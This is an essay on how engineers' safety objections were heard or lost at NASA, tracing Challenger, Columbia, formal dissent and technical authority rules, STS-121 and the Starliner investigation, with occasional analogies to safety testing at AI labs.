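Reinartz's question to everyone on the call came too late to be much use. Thiokol had just stated its official position, and an engineer who disagreed would have had to contradict four of his own executives in front of the company's customer. McDonald, who was in the same room as Reinartz, did not answer either, though he had argued against the launch during the caucus and did so again after the call. He said that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved flying outside the motor's qualified range. The managers at Kennedy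 told him this was not his concern and they would pass on his points as advice.

Reinartz and Mulloy treated the silence as agreement. Lucas said Reinartz had led him to believe that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. He said he would have objected if he had known that almost all the engineers opposed the launch. A roll call of the ten or so engineers in Utah would have taken a few minutes and shown the split, although some might have sided with their managers when questioned by name.

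### What the engineers could have shown

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had the evidence they needed but presented it badly. He thought a single chart plotting O-ring damage against temperature for all previous flights would have stopped the launch.

Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn it, because they knew the O-ring temperatures for only two flights, 51-C and 61-A. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for data including the launch temperatures for the other flights, but he received nothing. Air temperatures would not have been enough, because a ring's temperature depends on how long the shuttle has stood in the cold. On 51-C, the air was 64°F when the rings were 53°F.

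Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in this reply, but it is convincing about what the engineers knew. Its claim that they were not asserting a causal link between cold and leaking is less convincing. Boisjoly testified that he had argued in the caucus that temperature was "indeed a discriminator", and evidence from flight 61-A seemed to contradict this.

The 53°F limit was also hard to defend because, according to the article, the engineers privately thought no shuttle should fly until the joint was fixed. They had lost that argument in August 1985, so they settled for refusing to go beyond past experience. NASA's managers heard a precise limit with little support, when the real objection was that nobody understood the joint.

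The engineers could therefore show that the launch was far outside their experience, that the seals had leaked most on the coldest flight, and that cold rubber was slow to recover its shape in laboratory tests, but not how likely the seals were to fail.

### The risk at 31°F

The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published an estimate of that likelihood in 1989. In their introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, they ask what would have counted as proof that the launch was unsafe. They say the answer has to be a probability because O-ring damage is partly a matter of chance.

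Jeffrey Simonoff's *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (1999) works through a version of their analysis. It covers 23 of the 24 earlier flights, because the boosters from one were lost at sea. Each flight had six primary O-rings in its field joints, which makes 138 rings, and nine of them had damage. Simonoff used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. If *T* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the probability that a given ring suffers damage is

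$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(5.085 - 0.1156T)}}$$

At 31°F, the launch temperature that later analysts use, the expression in the inner brackets is 5.085 − 3.584, or about 1.50, so *p* is about 0.82. The formula therefore predicts damage to about five of the six rings. The predicted chance of damage to each ring is 26% at 53°F and under 3% at 75°F.

This result depends on including the flights without damage. In *Case Study*, Hancock (2020) fitted a straight line to only the seven flights with damage and found no significant effect of temperature. If temperature made no difference, chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong 57% of the time. For the trend across all 23 flights, that figure was 0.5%. Dalal and his co-authors believed that a chart of only the flights with damage had played an important part in the teleconference, but Simonoff reports that two Thiokol employees drew up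 such a comparison later to illustrate the reasoning, and that the charts faxed that night were even less informative.

The 82% estimate is very uncertain, as the standard 95% confidence interval for the same formula runs from about 16% to 99%. Leaving out flight 61-A raises Simonoff's estimate to 96%. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* shows that another published version of the data gives 99%, though it concludes that the version behind the 82% is the correct one.

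Much of the uncertainty comes from extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call this an enormous extrapolation and argue that logistic regression is poorly suited to it. They recommend combining the flight data with expert judgement. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) does this for the chance that at least one ring fails. The flight data alone give 99%, and adding an assumed prior belief of 80% at 31°F lowers the estimate to 87%, with a range of 62% to 99%. The statistician David Draper allowed for doubt about which formula to use and got a range of 33% to 100%, according to *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024).

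Even the low ends of these ranges are worrying. About 6.5% of the rings on earlier flights had damage, so 16% would be more than double the usual rate. *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* (2026) argues that a proper analysis of the uncertainty could have prevented the disaster. That is possible, but the ranges are mostly estimates of damage, and Marshall had been accepting damaged rings for years. A forecast of five damaged rings might not have changed the mind of a manager who believed that damaged rings still sealed.

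Dalal and his co-authors estimated the risk of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and about 2% at 60°F. A launch team required to show that the flight was safe could not have defended a 13% risk. But that risk would not have been enough for an objector required to prove that the joint would fail, because the shuttle would still probably have returned safely.

### Would better-informed managers have stopped the launch?

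The Rogers Commission concluded that the people who approved the launch would very probably not have done so if they had known all the facts. Thomas said he would have refused to launch below 53°F if he had known of that limit, and Lucas said he would have objected. These statements are weak evidence because both men were speaking with hindsight. Hardy's remark during the call that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection is better evidence, as is Lovingood's advice to Reinartz earlier that evening. Both suggest that a clear "no" from the contractor would normally have stopped a launch at Marshall.

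By midnight, though, Thiokol officially supported the launch. If Aldrich and Moore had been fully informed, they would have known that the contractor's managers were in favour and nearly all its engineers were against. It is hard to know how they would have weighed that. Aldrich heard in person Rockwell's doubts about the ice and went ahead, a decision the House committee called imprudent.

The House Committee on Science and Technology agreed that Marshall should have passed on the engineers' concerns. But it concluded that the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, rather than poor communication. It said that information about the joint had reached every level of management and that nobody had suggested grounding the fleet. It also thought NASA's internal reporting spread too much information, with little indication of which parts mattered.

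*The Challenger Accident*, a later chapter in Power to Explore, a history of the Marshall centre, goes further in Marshall's defence. It argues that the commission interpreted earlier events in light of the disaster and dismissed what Marshall's staff said. Like Vaughan, it holds that the managers honestly believed the joint was safe, and it adds that they had told their superiors so. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer who had criticised the design since the 1970s, told investigators that he had always felt free to phone anyone at the centre.

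These critics explain well why the shuttle was still flying with that joint in January 1986, but they are less helpful in explaining the final night. Whatever Mulloy and Reinartz believed about the joint, Aldrich and Moore approved the launch without knowing about the argument. The House committee also overstated how far the earlier information had spread, since Aldrich testified that the reviews of the seals in the summer of 1985 had bypassed his office.

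The risk estimates suggest that both explanations are partly right. Waiting for a warmer day would have cut the danger sharply, so telling Aldrich and Moore could well have saved this crew. But NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year. If every launch carried a 2% risk of a failed joint, the agency would have lost a shuttle about every two years.

### What happened to McDonald and Boisjoly

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recounts that Boisjoly and a colleague described the dispute to National Public Radio a few weeks after the accident. After Boisjoly and McDonald testified to the commission, Thiokol moved them away from their previous responsibilities. When the commission learned of this in May 1986, Rogers publicly criticised the company, and a member of Congress tried to bar it from government contracts.

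Thiokol reinstated McDonald and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. The shuttle returned to flight with the new design in September 1988, and McDonald stayed with the company until he retired. Boisjoly went on sick leave in 1986 and never went back to his job. He sued Thiokol, but a federal court dismissed the case in 1988. That year the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

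McDonald got his career back after a presidential commission and Congress took his side. An engineer who objects to a launch that then goes well is unlikely to get that kind of help.

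## How requests for evidence failed during Columbia's last flight

The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had some data and a meeting in which to argue about it. In January 2003, NASA engineers suspected that foam had damaged the space shuttle Columbia. They asked for photographs of its wing while it was in orbit, but never got them. Columbia broke up on 1 February on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

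The fullest account is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which draws on e-mails, meeting transcripts and more than 200 interviews. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. It made a hole in the reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) that protected the edge from heat. During re-entry, hot air got in and melted the wing's aluminium structure.

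### How foam loss became acceptable

The foam kept ice from forming on the tank. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, and the shuttle's heat shield was designed to withstand only trivial impacts. But debris damaged the shuttle on every flight. As the shuttle kept returning safely, managers came to see foam damage as something to repair between flights. The Board identified this as another case of Vaughan's normalization of deviance.

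Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-carved block of foam where the shuttle was attached to the tank. The Board found that this ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to show it, a rate of about 10%. NASA had not noticed two of these losses at the time.

The last loss before Columbia's final flight came in October 2002, on STS-112, when a chunk of the ramp hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve the problem, or show it was harmless, before the next launch. NASA had classified every earlier ramp loss it knew of this way. This time the shuttle programme's managers instead assigned an "action", a task to find the cause, with a deadline after the next launch. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

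At the readiness review for the next flight, STS-113, the manager of the tank project said that the tank was safe to fly with no added risk. Among his reasons were that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the ramp's design had not changed, though it had. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp area would not shed foam. It got this figure by starting the count after three of the known losses and including the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam.

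NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, questioned the tank project's reasoning, and participants in the review agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" rather than "not a safety-of-flight issue". Under the new label, foam counted as a danger, but nobody had to change the tank. Managers did not discuss foam at the review for Columbia's flight because the rules required them to discuss open anomalies but not open actions.

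### The deadline for Node 2

NASA headquarters wanted to launch Node 2, a module for the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA feared losing support from the White House and Congress if it missed the date. Meeting the date would take ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch. By December 2002, the programme's own managers expected to be one or two months late.

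Columbia was on a research flight and did not visit the station, but its foam strike could still affect the schedule. If managers decided that foam was a serious problem, NASA's rules would require them to solve it before the next shuttle launch, which was due in about a month.

Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which was responsible for decisions during Columbia's flight, and was also helping to manage the next launch. On 21 January she told the team that they could do little about the foam during the flight, and that she was more interested in whether the earlier reasons for flying had been good. Later that morning she read the charts from the STS-113 review and wrote to the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended that review without questioning the reasoning.

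Senior NASA managers denied that there was undue pressure to meet the date, but many of their staff disagreed, and the Board thought the evidence supported the staff. The Board was less certain that the pressure affected decisions about Columbia, saying that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. Ham's remarks are good evidence that she was thinking about the next launch, but they don't show that she refused photographs to protect the schedule.

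### Three requests for photographs

NASA's photo analysts spotted the strike on 17 January, the day after launch. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and none of their cameras had a clear view of the impact. The US military could photograph a shuttle in orbit, so the analysts' chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, to look into getting pictures. Hale agreed but did not call the military until 22 January, after a holiday weekend.

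Meanwhile engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, formed a Debris Assessment Team. Rodney Rocha of NASA and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance led it. NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team", which would have had defined duties and worked directly for the programme's managers. Nobody gave the group that status, so although it had a deadline of 24 January, no manager directed its work.

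Two more requests came from this team on 21 January. Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager whose staff were on the team, asked Lambert Austin, a senior shuttle manager, what it would take to get pictures. Austin phoned a Defense Department office but said he was only gathering information. Rocha e-mailed the other request to Paul Shack, his manager in the engineering department: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" The whole team supported this request. But because Rocha had gone through his department instead of the mission's chain of command, shuttle managers saw it as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

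All three requests ended the next morning. Austin told Ham about the requests he and Hale had started, and she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They all said no, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. At 8:30 a.m. a NASA liaison officer cancelled the request to the military, less than 90 minutes after NASA had made it. The team believed that managers had considered its request and turned it down. According to the Board, the cancellation was partly a response to Hale's call, and managers had not meant it as a final answer to the team.

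The Board also listed eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage:

| Date | Opportunity | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Rocha asked whether the crew would inspect the wing | Nobody replied |
| 21 January | The astronaut David Brown had probably filmed more of the tank than the 35 seconds he sent down | Nobody asked him for the rest |
| 21 January | NASA and military imagery staff discussed a possible request at an unrelated meeting | Nobody followed it up |
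| 22 January | Hale asked the military to start planning for pictures | Ham stopped it |
| 22 January | Mike Card, a headquarters safety manager, discussed pictures with a safety official in Houston | The official had heard that the strike was within past experience |
| 22 January | Card also raised the matter with O'Connor | O'Connor left it to the shuttle's managers |
| 23 January | Barbara Conte of Mission Control offered to help Rocha, then told a flight director of his concern | The director checked with a colleague and called it "a dead issue" |
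| 29 January | Card discussed a military offer of pictures with NASA's head of space flight, William Readdy | Readdy accepted only if it did not interfere with the mission, and nobody took any |

Brown's film might have confirmed that foam was missing from the tank, but it would not have shown the wing. The contacts with O'Connor and Readdy were more important opportunities because both were senior enough to press for pictures themselves, yet deferred to managers who had already decided the strike was not dangerous.

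### A need nobody could prove

A manager told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need" for them. When the Board later asked team members what this meant, most of them shrugged. In practice, the demand was circular:

1. To get pictures, the team had to show that it needed them.
2. To show that, it had to show that the foam might have caused dangerous damage.
3. To show that, it had to know where the foam had hit and how deep the damage went.
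4. To find that out, it needed pictures.

The team discussed the problem on 22 January and concluded that the pictures were important but that it could not call them mandatory. The next day it considered adding a slide about them to its final briefing but dropped the idea.

As with Challenger, the objectors had to prove there was danger. Thiokol's engineers were arguing over data that both sides could see, but Columbia's managers demanded proof while controlling access to the evidence. A tester at an AI lab would be in the same position as Columbia's objectors if she had to show that a model was unsafe before she could get another week with it to investigate a worrying result.

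After learning that managers would not request pictures, Rocha wrote an e-mail calling this the "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" answer. He warned of "potentially grave hazards" and mentioned that NASA used posters to tell staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the message and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told the Board he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. When Conte offered the next day to try to get the pictures through Mission Control, Rocha declined because he thought the same managers would still have to agree.

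It is hard to know whether sending the e-mail would have changed anything. Rocha had already told Shack and other engineering managers that the damage could range from acceptable to "horrible". In the unsent e-mail, he was blunter and asked for a conversation with the head of engineering before the Mission Management Team's next meeting.

### How the uncertainty disappeared

Without pictures, the team had to calculate the damage. For the heat-resistant tiles under the wing it used Crater, a formula that predicts how deep a piece of debris will go:

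$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here *p* is the depth, and *L*, *d* and *ρ*<sub>P</sub> are the debris's length, diameter and density. *V* is its speed at right angles to the surface, and *V*\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. *S*<sub>T</sub> and *ρ*<sub>T</sub> are the tile's strength and density.

If the debris's shape and other properties stay the same, doubling its diameter doubles the predicted depth. But engineers had validated the formula only for diameters up to 2 inches, and the team had to enter 6 inches. The test pieces were no larger than 3 cubic inches. The Board estimated that the foam was 400 times that volume, and the team believed at the time that it was 640 times.

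The Crater formula predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which could have let heat burn through the wing. The team discounted the prediction because the formula had overestimated damage in the small-scale tests and did not account for the tiles' tougher lower layer. Nobody had checked whether either reason held for such a large piece of foam.

The team's analysis of the RCC, where the foam had actually hit, was even weaker. A similar formula, based on tests with ice, predicted that debris would penetrate if it struck at more than 15 degrees. One of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting the RCC at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that it would not penetrate because foam is less dense than ice. Some were uncomfortable with this, but the team did no further analysis of the RCC.

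The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. More experienced colleagues in California had just handed this work over to his office in Houston, and nobody consulted them.

On 24 January the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support for the flight. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The team said it had found no safety-of-flight issue but stressed that it did not know where the foam had hit and was using Crater far outside its tested range. One slide put the size difference between the foam and the test pieces on its last line, under a title that said the test data indicated "conservatism". Edward Tufte, who had also criticised Thiokol's charts, suggested that a better title would have called the models irrelevant.

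That briefing took 40 minutes. An hour after it began, McCormack summarised it for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle. Ham asked whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and McCormack said yes. Nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

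The night before, a flight director had sent Columbia's crew an even more confident e-mail, saying there was "absolutely no concern for entry", although the team had not yet presented its results.

Engineers themselves also limited who saw some of the bad news. Bob Daugherty, a NASA landing-gear specialist, arranged after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tyres, in case heat had got into the wheel well. He circulated the encouraging results widely but sent the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers in Houston.

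On 26 January Rocha reviewed the last case, possible damage near the landing-gear door, and agreed that there was no safety-of-flight issue. He also warned McCormack that Ham had probably been left thinking two days earlier that the analysis was complete. The next day a manager asked Rocha and several other engineers whether they accepted the conclusion, and all of them did, though most of the team still wanted pictures.

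The engineers reached the same wrong conclusion as their managers, though they knew how weak the evidence for it was. People who are asked whether they disagree with a conclusion may not mention that they think the evidence is too weak to support any conclusion.

### Could NASA have saved the crew?

Ham said nobody had a requirement for pictures, and she later said publicly that she had not known the Debris Assessment Team wanted them. Several facts support her account. Austin and Hale had contacted the military without her permission, and the managers she asked all denied making an official request. Calvin Schomburg, whom managers regarded as an expert on the heat shield, had told them the damage would be minor, and the team's own findings later seemed to confirm this.

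But according to the Board's reconstruction, Austin had told Ham about White's enquiry, which came from the engineers analysing the strike. She could have asked them directly. Schomburg was an expert on tiles but not on RCC. When Ham asked on 22 January whether foam was too light to cause dangerous damage, Austin replied "NO" and listed the RCC panels among the most critical areas. His answer came after the cancellation, but there was still time to ask for pictures again.

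Managers also believed that pictures would be useless because nothing could be done in orbit. Ham gave this as a reason for not pursuing them, according to notes the Board obtained. The engineers had indeed found no re-entry path that would substantially reduce heating around the damage. Managers also doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could see.

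At the Board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had discovered the damage early. It considered two options:

- **Rescue:** Atlantis, another shuttle, was already being prepared for a launch on 1 March. With crews working around the clock, NASA could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. If Columbia's crew had limited their activity, they could have stayed in orbit until 15 February, when the equipment that removed carbon dioxide from their air would run out. They would have crossed to Atlantis in spacesuits.
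- **Repair:** Astronauts would have filled the hole with scraps of metal, held in place by a bag of water that had frozen in space. They would have bailed out before landing. NASA rated this "high risk" because it could not verify that the repair would survive re-entry.

The Board called the rescue challenging but feasible. That finding depended on generous assumptions, including a flawless countdown and NASA being willing to launch Atlantis with the same foam problem. Still, the study undermines the managers' position, because they had ruled out a rescue without looking into it.

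The timing also affects how much weight to put on Ham's decision. In the study's scenario, pictures on the third day of the flight were inconclusive, and a spacewalk on the fifth day found the hole. The Board thought a rescue conceivable if NASA had known for certain about the damage before the seventh day, which was the day Ham ended the requests. Hale's delay over the holiday weekend may therefore have reduced the crew's chances at least as much as Ham's cancellation did, though a late start might still have left some of the five-day margin between Atlantis being ready and Columbia's supplies running out.

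### Why the Board saw Challenger again

The Board concluded that NASA's organisation and culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had. It found many of the same failures that the Rogers Commission had described in 1986. Managers had again taken past success as evidence of safety, worked under schedule pressure and made engineers prove that something was dangerous. Engineers' doubts had again not reached the people making decisions.

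Safety staff had also been largely silent, although they attended the important meetings. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the programmes continued to pay for the safety staff who were supposed to check them. Steven Wallace, a Board member, said "It didn't get fixed last time" in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*.

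According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that sets out the parallels, so the comparison is not fully independent support for her theory. But the same problems appear in the e-mails and transcripts, which don't depend on her interpretation.

Challenger could not launch until managers approved it, so they at least had to respond to Thiokol's objection. Columbia, by contrast, was already in orbit, and the flight would continue as planned unless someone intervened, so managers never had to formally decide that the wing was safe enough for re-entry.

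The Board recommended that NASA arrange for pictures of every shuttle in orbit and inspect the heat shield early in every mission. These measures would have spared engineers having to justify a request for evidence.

The Board also recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would control the shuttle's technical requirements and be able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly. Had it existed at the time of STS-112, managers with a launch date to meet could not have downgraded that flight's foam loss to an "action".

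## Formal dissent and independent technical authority at NASA

After the Columbia accident, NASA gave engineering, safety and medical officials a formal say in decisions about risk, separate from that of each programme's managers. It also gave every employee a procedure for taking a disagreement up the hierarchy. Two later flights tested these arrangements. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed a shuttle launch, and the agency launched anyway. In 2024 staff argued for weeks over whether two astronauts should come home in Boeing's Starliner capsule.

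### The three technical authorities

A technical authority is an official who can approve or refuse technical decisions on a project without answering to its manager. NASA's *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook* (2020) lists three kinds, which cover engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical matters. These officials get their power from the Administrator, who heads the agency, and their funding does not pass through the programmes they check. They form an independent view of a project's risks, rule on requests to waive technical requirements and run the dissent procedure. The project's manager is still responsible for the project's safety. NASA last amended the handbook in December 2023, and it was due for renewal in January 2025.

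NASA's first design for independent technical authority borrowed from SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, according to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023). The agency proposed "warrant holders" who would be independent of each programme's managers and funding. It later dropped the warrants for a system closer to the one Goddard already had, which balances project management against engineering and safety.

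At Goddard, engineering authority passes from the Administrator through the associate administrator, the chief engineer, the centre's director and several layers of engineering managers to the lead systems engineer on each project. Lead systems engineers work on their projects every day, which gives them the access to evidence that Columbia's engineers lacked, but they also share colleagues and deadlines with the people they are supposed to check. As a partial safeguard, NASA expects them to present the view of the wider engineering community, even if it differs from their own.

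The two lines of authority meet at the associate administrator and the Administrator, who oversee both the technical officials and the programmes. A dispute that goes high enough therefore reaches someone who is also responsible for the schedule.

In February 2017 a NASA team began to examine whether the system, including its funding, met the intent of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. NASA (2018) reported that the team had developed five proposals.

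### Who has to agree to a safety risk

NASA's rules for managing spaceflight projects (NPR 7120.5) require up to three parties to approve a safety risk. The relevant technical authorities must agree, on the technical merits, that the residual risk is acceptable. The responsible manager must formally accept it. If the risk is to human life, the people who will take it, such as the astronauts on a crewed flight, must also formally consent, either themselves or through an official spokesperson and their supervisors.

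A technical authority can stop a project manager from accepting a risk alone by refusing to agree, and the dispute then moves up a level. The Administrator can overrule everyone below, including the technical authority.

Consent protects people only if they know what they are agreeing to. Columbia's crew were told by e-mail that there was no concern about re-entry, so they had no reason to object to it. AI labs face a more basic difficulty because most of the people a released model might harm have no connection with the company. The closest equivalent to the crew's consent would be someone appointed to refuse a risk on those people's behalf.

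### Formal dissent, step by step

NASA's handbook gives an employee who hears a decision three choices: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. The third is for a substantive disagreement that the employee thinks important enough for higher management to settle. Together, the handbook and NPR 7120.5 set out these steps:

1. The dissenter asks for NASA to record the disagreement and resolve it through the procedure. Complaining in a meeting does not count.
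2. The two sides agree on as many of the facts as they can.
3. They write down those facts, both positions, the reasons for each and what each side recommends.
4. They present the case together to the next level of management and notify the level above that. Managers at least two levels above the original decision therefore know about the dispute.
5. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome or the process can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the Administrator. A centre's director can ask for a faster hearing at any level.
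6. Management explains its decision to the dissenter, and the project keeps a record of it.

In urgent cases the two sides can present their arguments orally and complete the paperwork afterwards.

Most of these steps address something that went wrong in the shuttle program. If the O-ring dispute had been reported two levels up, both Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore would have heard about it the night before Challenger's launch. Writing the case jointly also makes it harder for a manager to soften an objection while passing it on, as happened when a three-minute summary replaced a 40-minute briefing on Columbia's wing.

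The procedure would also help at an AI lab. If a tester found that a model refused only 60 of 100 harmful requests in one language, the tester and the head of safeguards would meet and sign a page giving that figure. They might still disagree about whether it mattered, but the executive would see the number instead of a phrase like "some residual multilingual weakness".

An objector still faces several obstacles. A dissent needs a "clear and sound rationale", and Hyde and colleagues describe the process as data-driven. Roger Boisjoly, who could say only that the cold was "away from goodness", might have struggled to meet that standard, and the Columbia engineers needed photographs to get the data. The procedure also begins only after someone has made a decision, so it offers little to an employee who sees managers leaning towards a bad one. The listed steps do not include pausing the work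 while managers hear the case.

Hyde and colleagues expect technical authorities to seek out people who may disagree with a decision, explain any objection to the project's manager and try to settle it informally. If that fails, they should guide the dissenter through the formal process.

### Reporting dissent and resolving it

NASA's procedure goes further than many others in the US government. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, compared the dissent channels of six federal agencies and divided them into two types. Reporting channels ensure that leaders hear about a disagreement but give them little obligation to investigate or reply. Resolution channels are meant to reach a conclusion on the disputed question.

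The best-known reporting channel is the State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971 during the Vietnam War. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes used it to criticise how the department divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and according to an award citation, his message prompted leaders to rethink their approach. But Elizabeth Shackelford, a former diplomat, wrote that the channel is more accurately pictured as a shredder.

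NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have formal channels for resolving internal dissent. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found that such channels mostly exist where disputes are technical. They take longer than other dissent channels and need more of senior managers' time, but are much more likely to lead to identifiable changes.

The distinction is useful for judging any company's dissent channel. An employee who uses a reporting channel knows only that someone received the message, whereas a resolution channel requires someone to answer the objection, although the answer may be no.

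### STS-121: a recorded "no-go"

NASA was still working out these rules in June 2006, when it held the flight readiness review for STS-121, the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. On the first, in July 2005, the fuel tank had again shed a large piece of foam. NASA removed the long foam ramps that the piece had come from, but kept the smaller "ice/frost ramps", which covered brackets on the outside of the tank. The shuttle programme's hazard analysis rated foam loss from these ramps as "probable" over the life of the programme and potentially "catastrophic".

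The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded "no-go" because they wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before flying. O'Connor had also been head of safety during Columbia's last flight, when he let the shuttle's managers decide whether to get photographs.

The Administrator, Michael Griffin, attended the review and decided to launch. He gave three main reasons:

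- The foam threatened the shuttle more than its crew. Astronauts would inspect the heat shield in orbit, and if they found serious damage they could wait on the International Space Station for another shuttle to collect them.
- He doubted the "probable" rating, given how many times the shuttle had flown with these ramps.
- NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010. Waiting for a redesign would squeeze the remaining flights into less time and create the schedule pressure that had contributed to earlier accidents.

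Griffin accepted that he was risking the programme, and said he would move to end it if NASA lost another shuttle.

Scolese and O'Connor did not contest the decision. In a joint statement, they said that they still wanted the ramps redesigned but believed the crew could return safely, and that Griffin had heard all the engineering positions before choosing. They had little to gain from an appeal within NASA, because Griffin was the highest person they could appeal to. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

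This override was very different from Challenger's. Griffin, who approved the launch, heard the objections directly from the people making them, and both sides explained their positions in public. Nobody asked the objectors to prove that foam would come off. Griffin disagreed with them about how much risk to accept, and his job required him to make that judgement.

A weakness of his first argument was that the rescue shuttle would have launched with the same kind of ramps on its own tank, so a foam strike serious enough to strand the first crew would also have been a reason to worry about the rescue crew. The safe landing doesn't settle who was right, because a risk that NASA thought likely to materialise at some point over many flights would usually not do so on any given flight.

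### How Starliner came to fly with a known fault

Starliner and SpaceX's Crew Dragon are the two capsules that companies built under contract to carry NASA's astronauts to the space station. Starliner first launched with a crew on 5 June 2024, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on a mission planned to last about a week. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and it docked.

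In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team to investigate the flight. A year later the agency released the team's report and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the report is 312 pages long and based its organisational findings on 66 interviews.

Starliner's thrusters had also failed on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might overheat beyond their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. The investigators concluded that this had the effect of "mischaracterizing the severity" of the danger.

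That finding also means the astronauts' consent offered less protection. Wilmore and Williams knew they were flying a test mission, but they could agree only to the risk as NASA understood and described it. The technical authorities' independence did not solve this problem either. The investigators named NASA's "hands-off" contract with Boeing as one root cause, because it left the agency without enough data about the spacecraft.

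Another root cause was the culture of the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office that managed the contract. The office wanted working capsules from two companies so that NASA would not depend on one, and the investigators found that this led it to accept more risk. NASA's current Administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote to staff that witnesses routinely believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. The team was also under schedule pressure, because for 41 of the 60 months before the flight it was within six months of a planned launch date.

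### Eleven weeks of argument

After the Starliner capsule docked, managers had to decide whether the astronauts would ride home in it. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reprints the investigators' main findings on dissent. Roberto had earlier studied the Columbia accident and saw many of the same problems in the Starliner case.

The investigators found that leaders of the Commercial Crew Program and Boeing consistently conveyed that they were ready to accept the risk and bring the crew back on Starliner. Many staff thought this was premature. The technical authorities, the space station programme and the flight operations directorate, which includes the astronauts, felt that managers undervalued or ignored their views. Some people stopped trying, and one interviewee recalled others saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what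 he wants."

Some interviewees traced this attitude to the shuttle program. Several managers had worked on shuttle operations, where a crew often had no other way home, and may have assumed that NASA had to accept the risk of using Starliner.

The meetings made matters worse. The Space Review reports that they had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend every one in case it decided the crew's return. Technical teams said they lacked time between meetings to examine the data. Interviewees described yelling, and one called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Some also felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had felt the same reversal of the burden of proof in 1986.

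SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reproduces investigators' findings that staff outside the programme felt shut out of critical decisions, while the programme's managers felt overwhelmed by outside input. The investigators also found that NASA's crew and station programmes and Boeing had overlapping roles, which left it unclear who had authority to decide.

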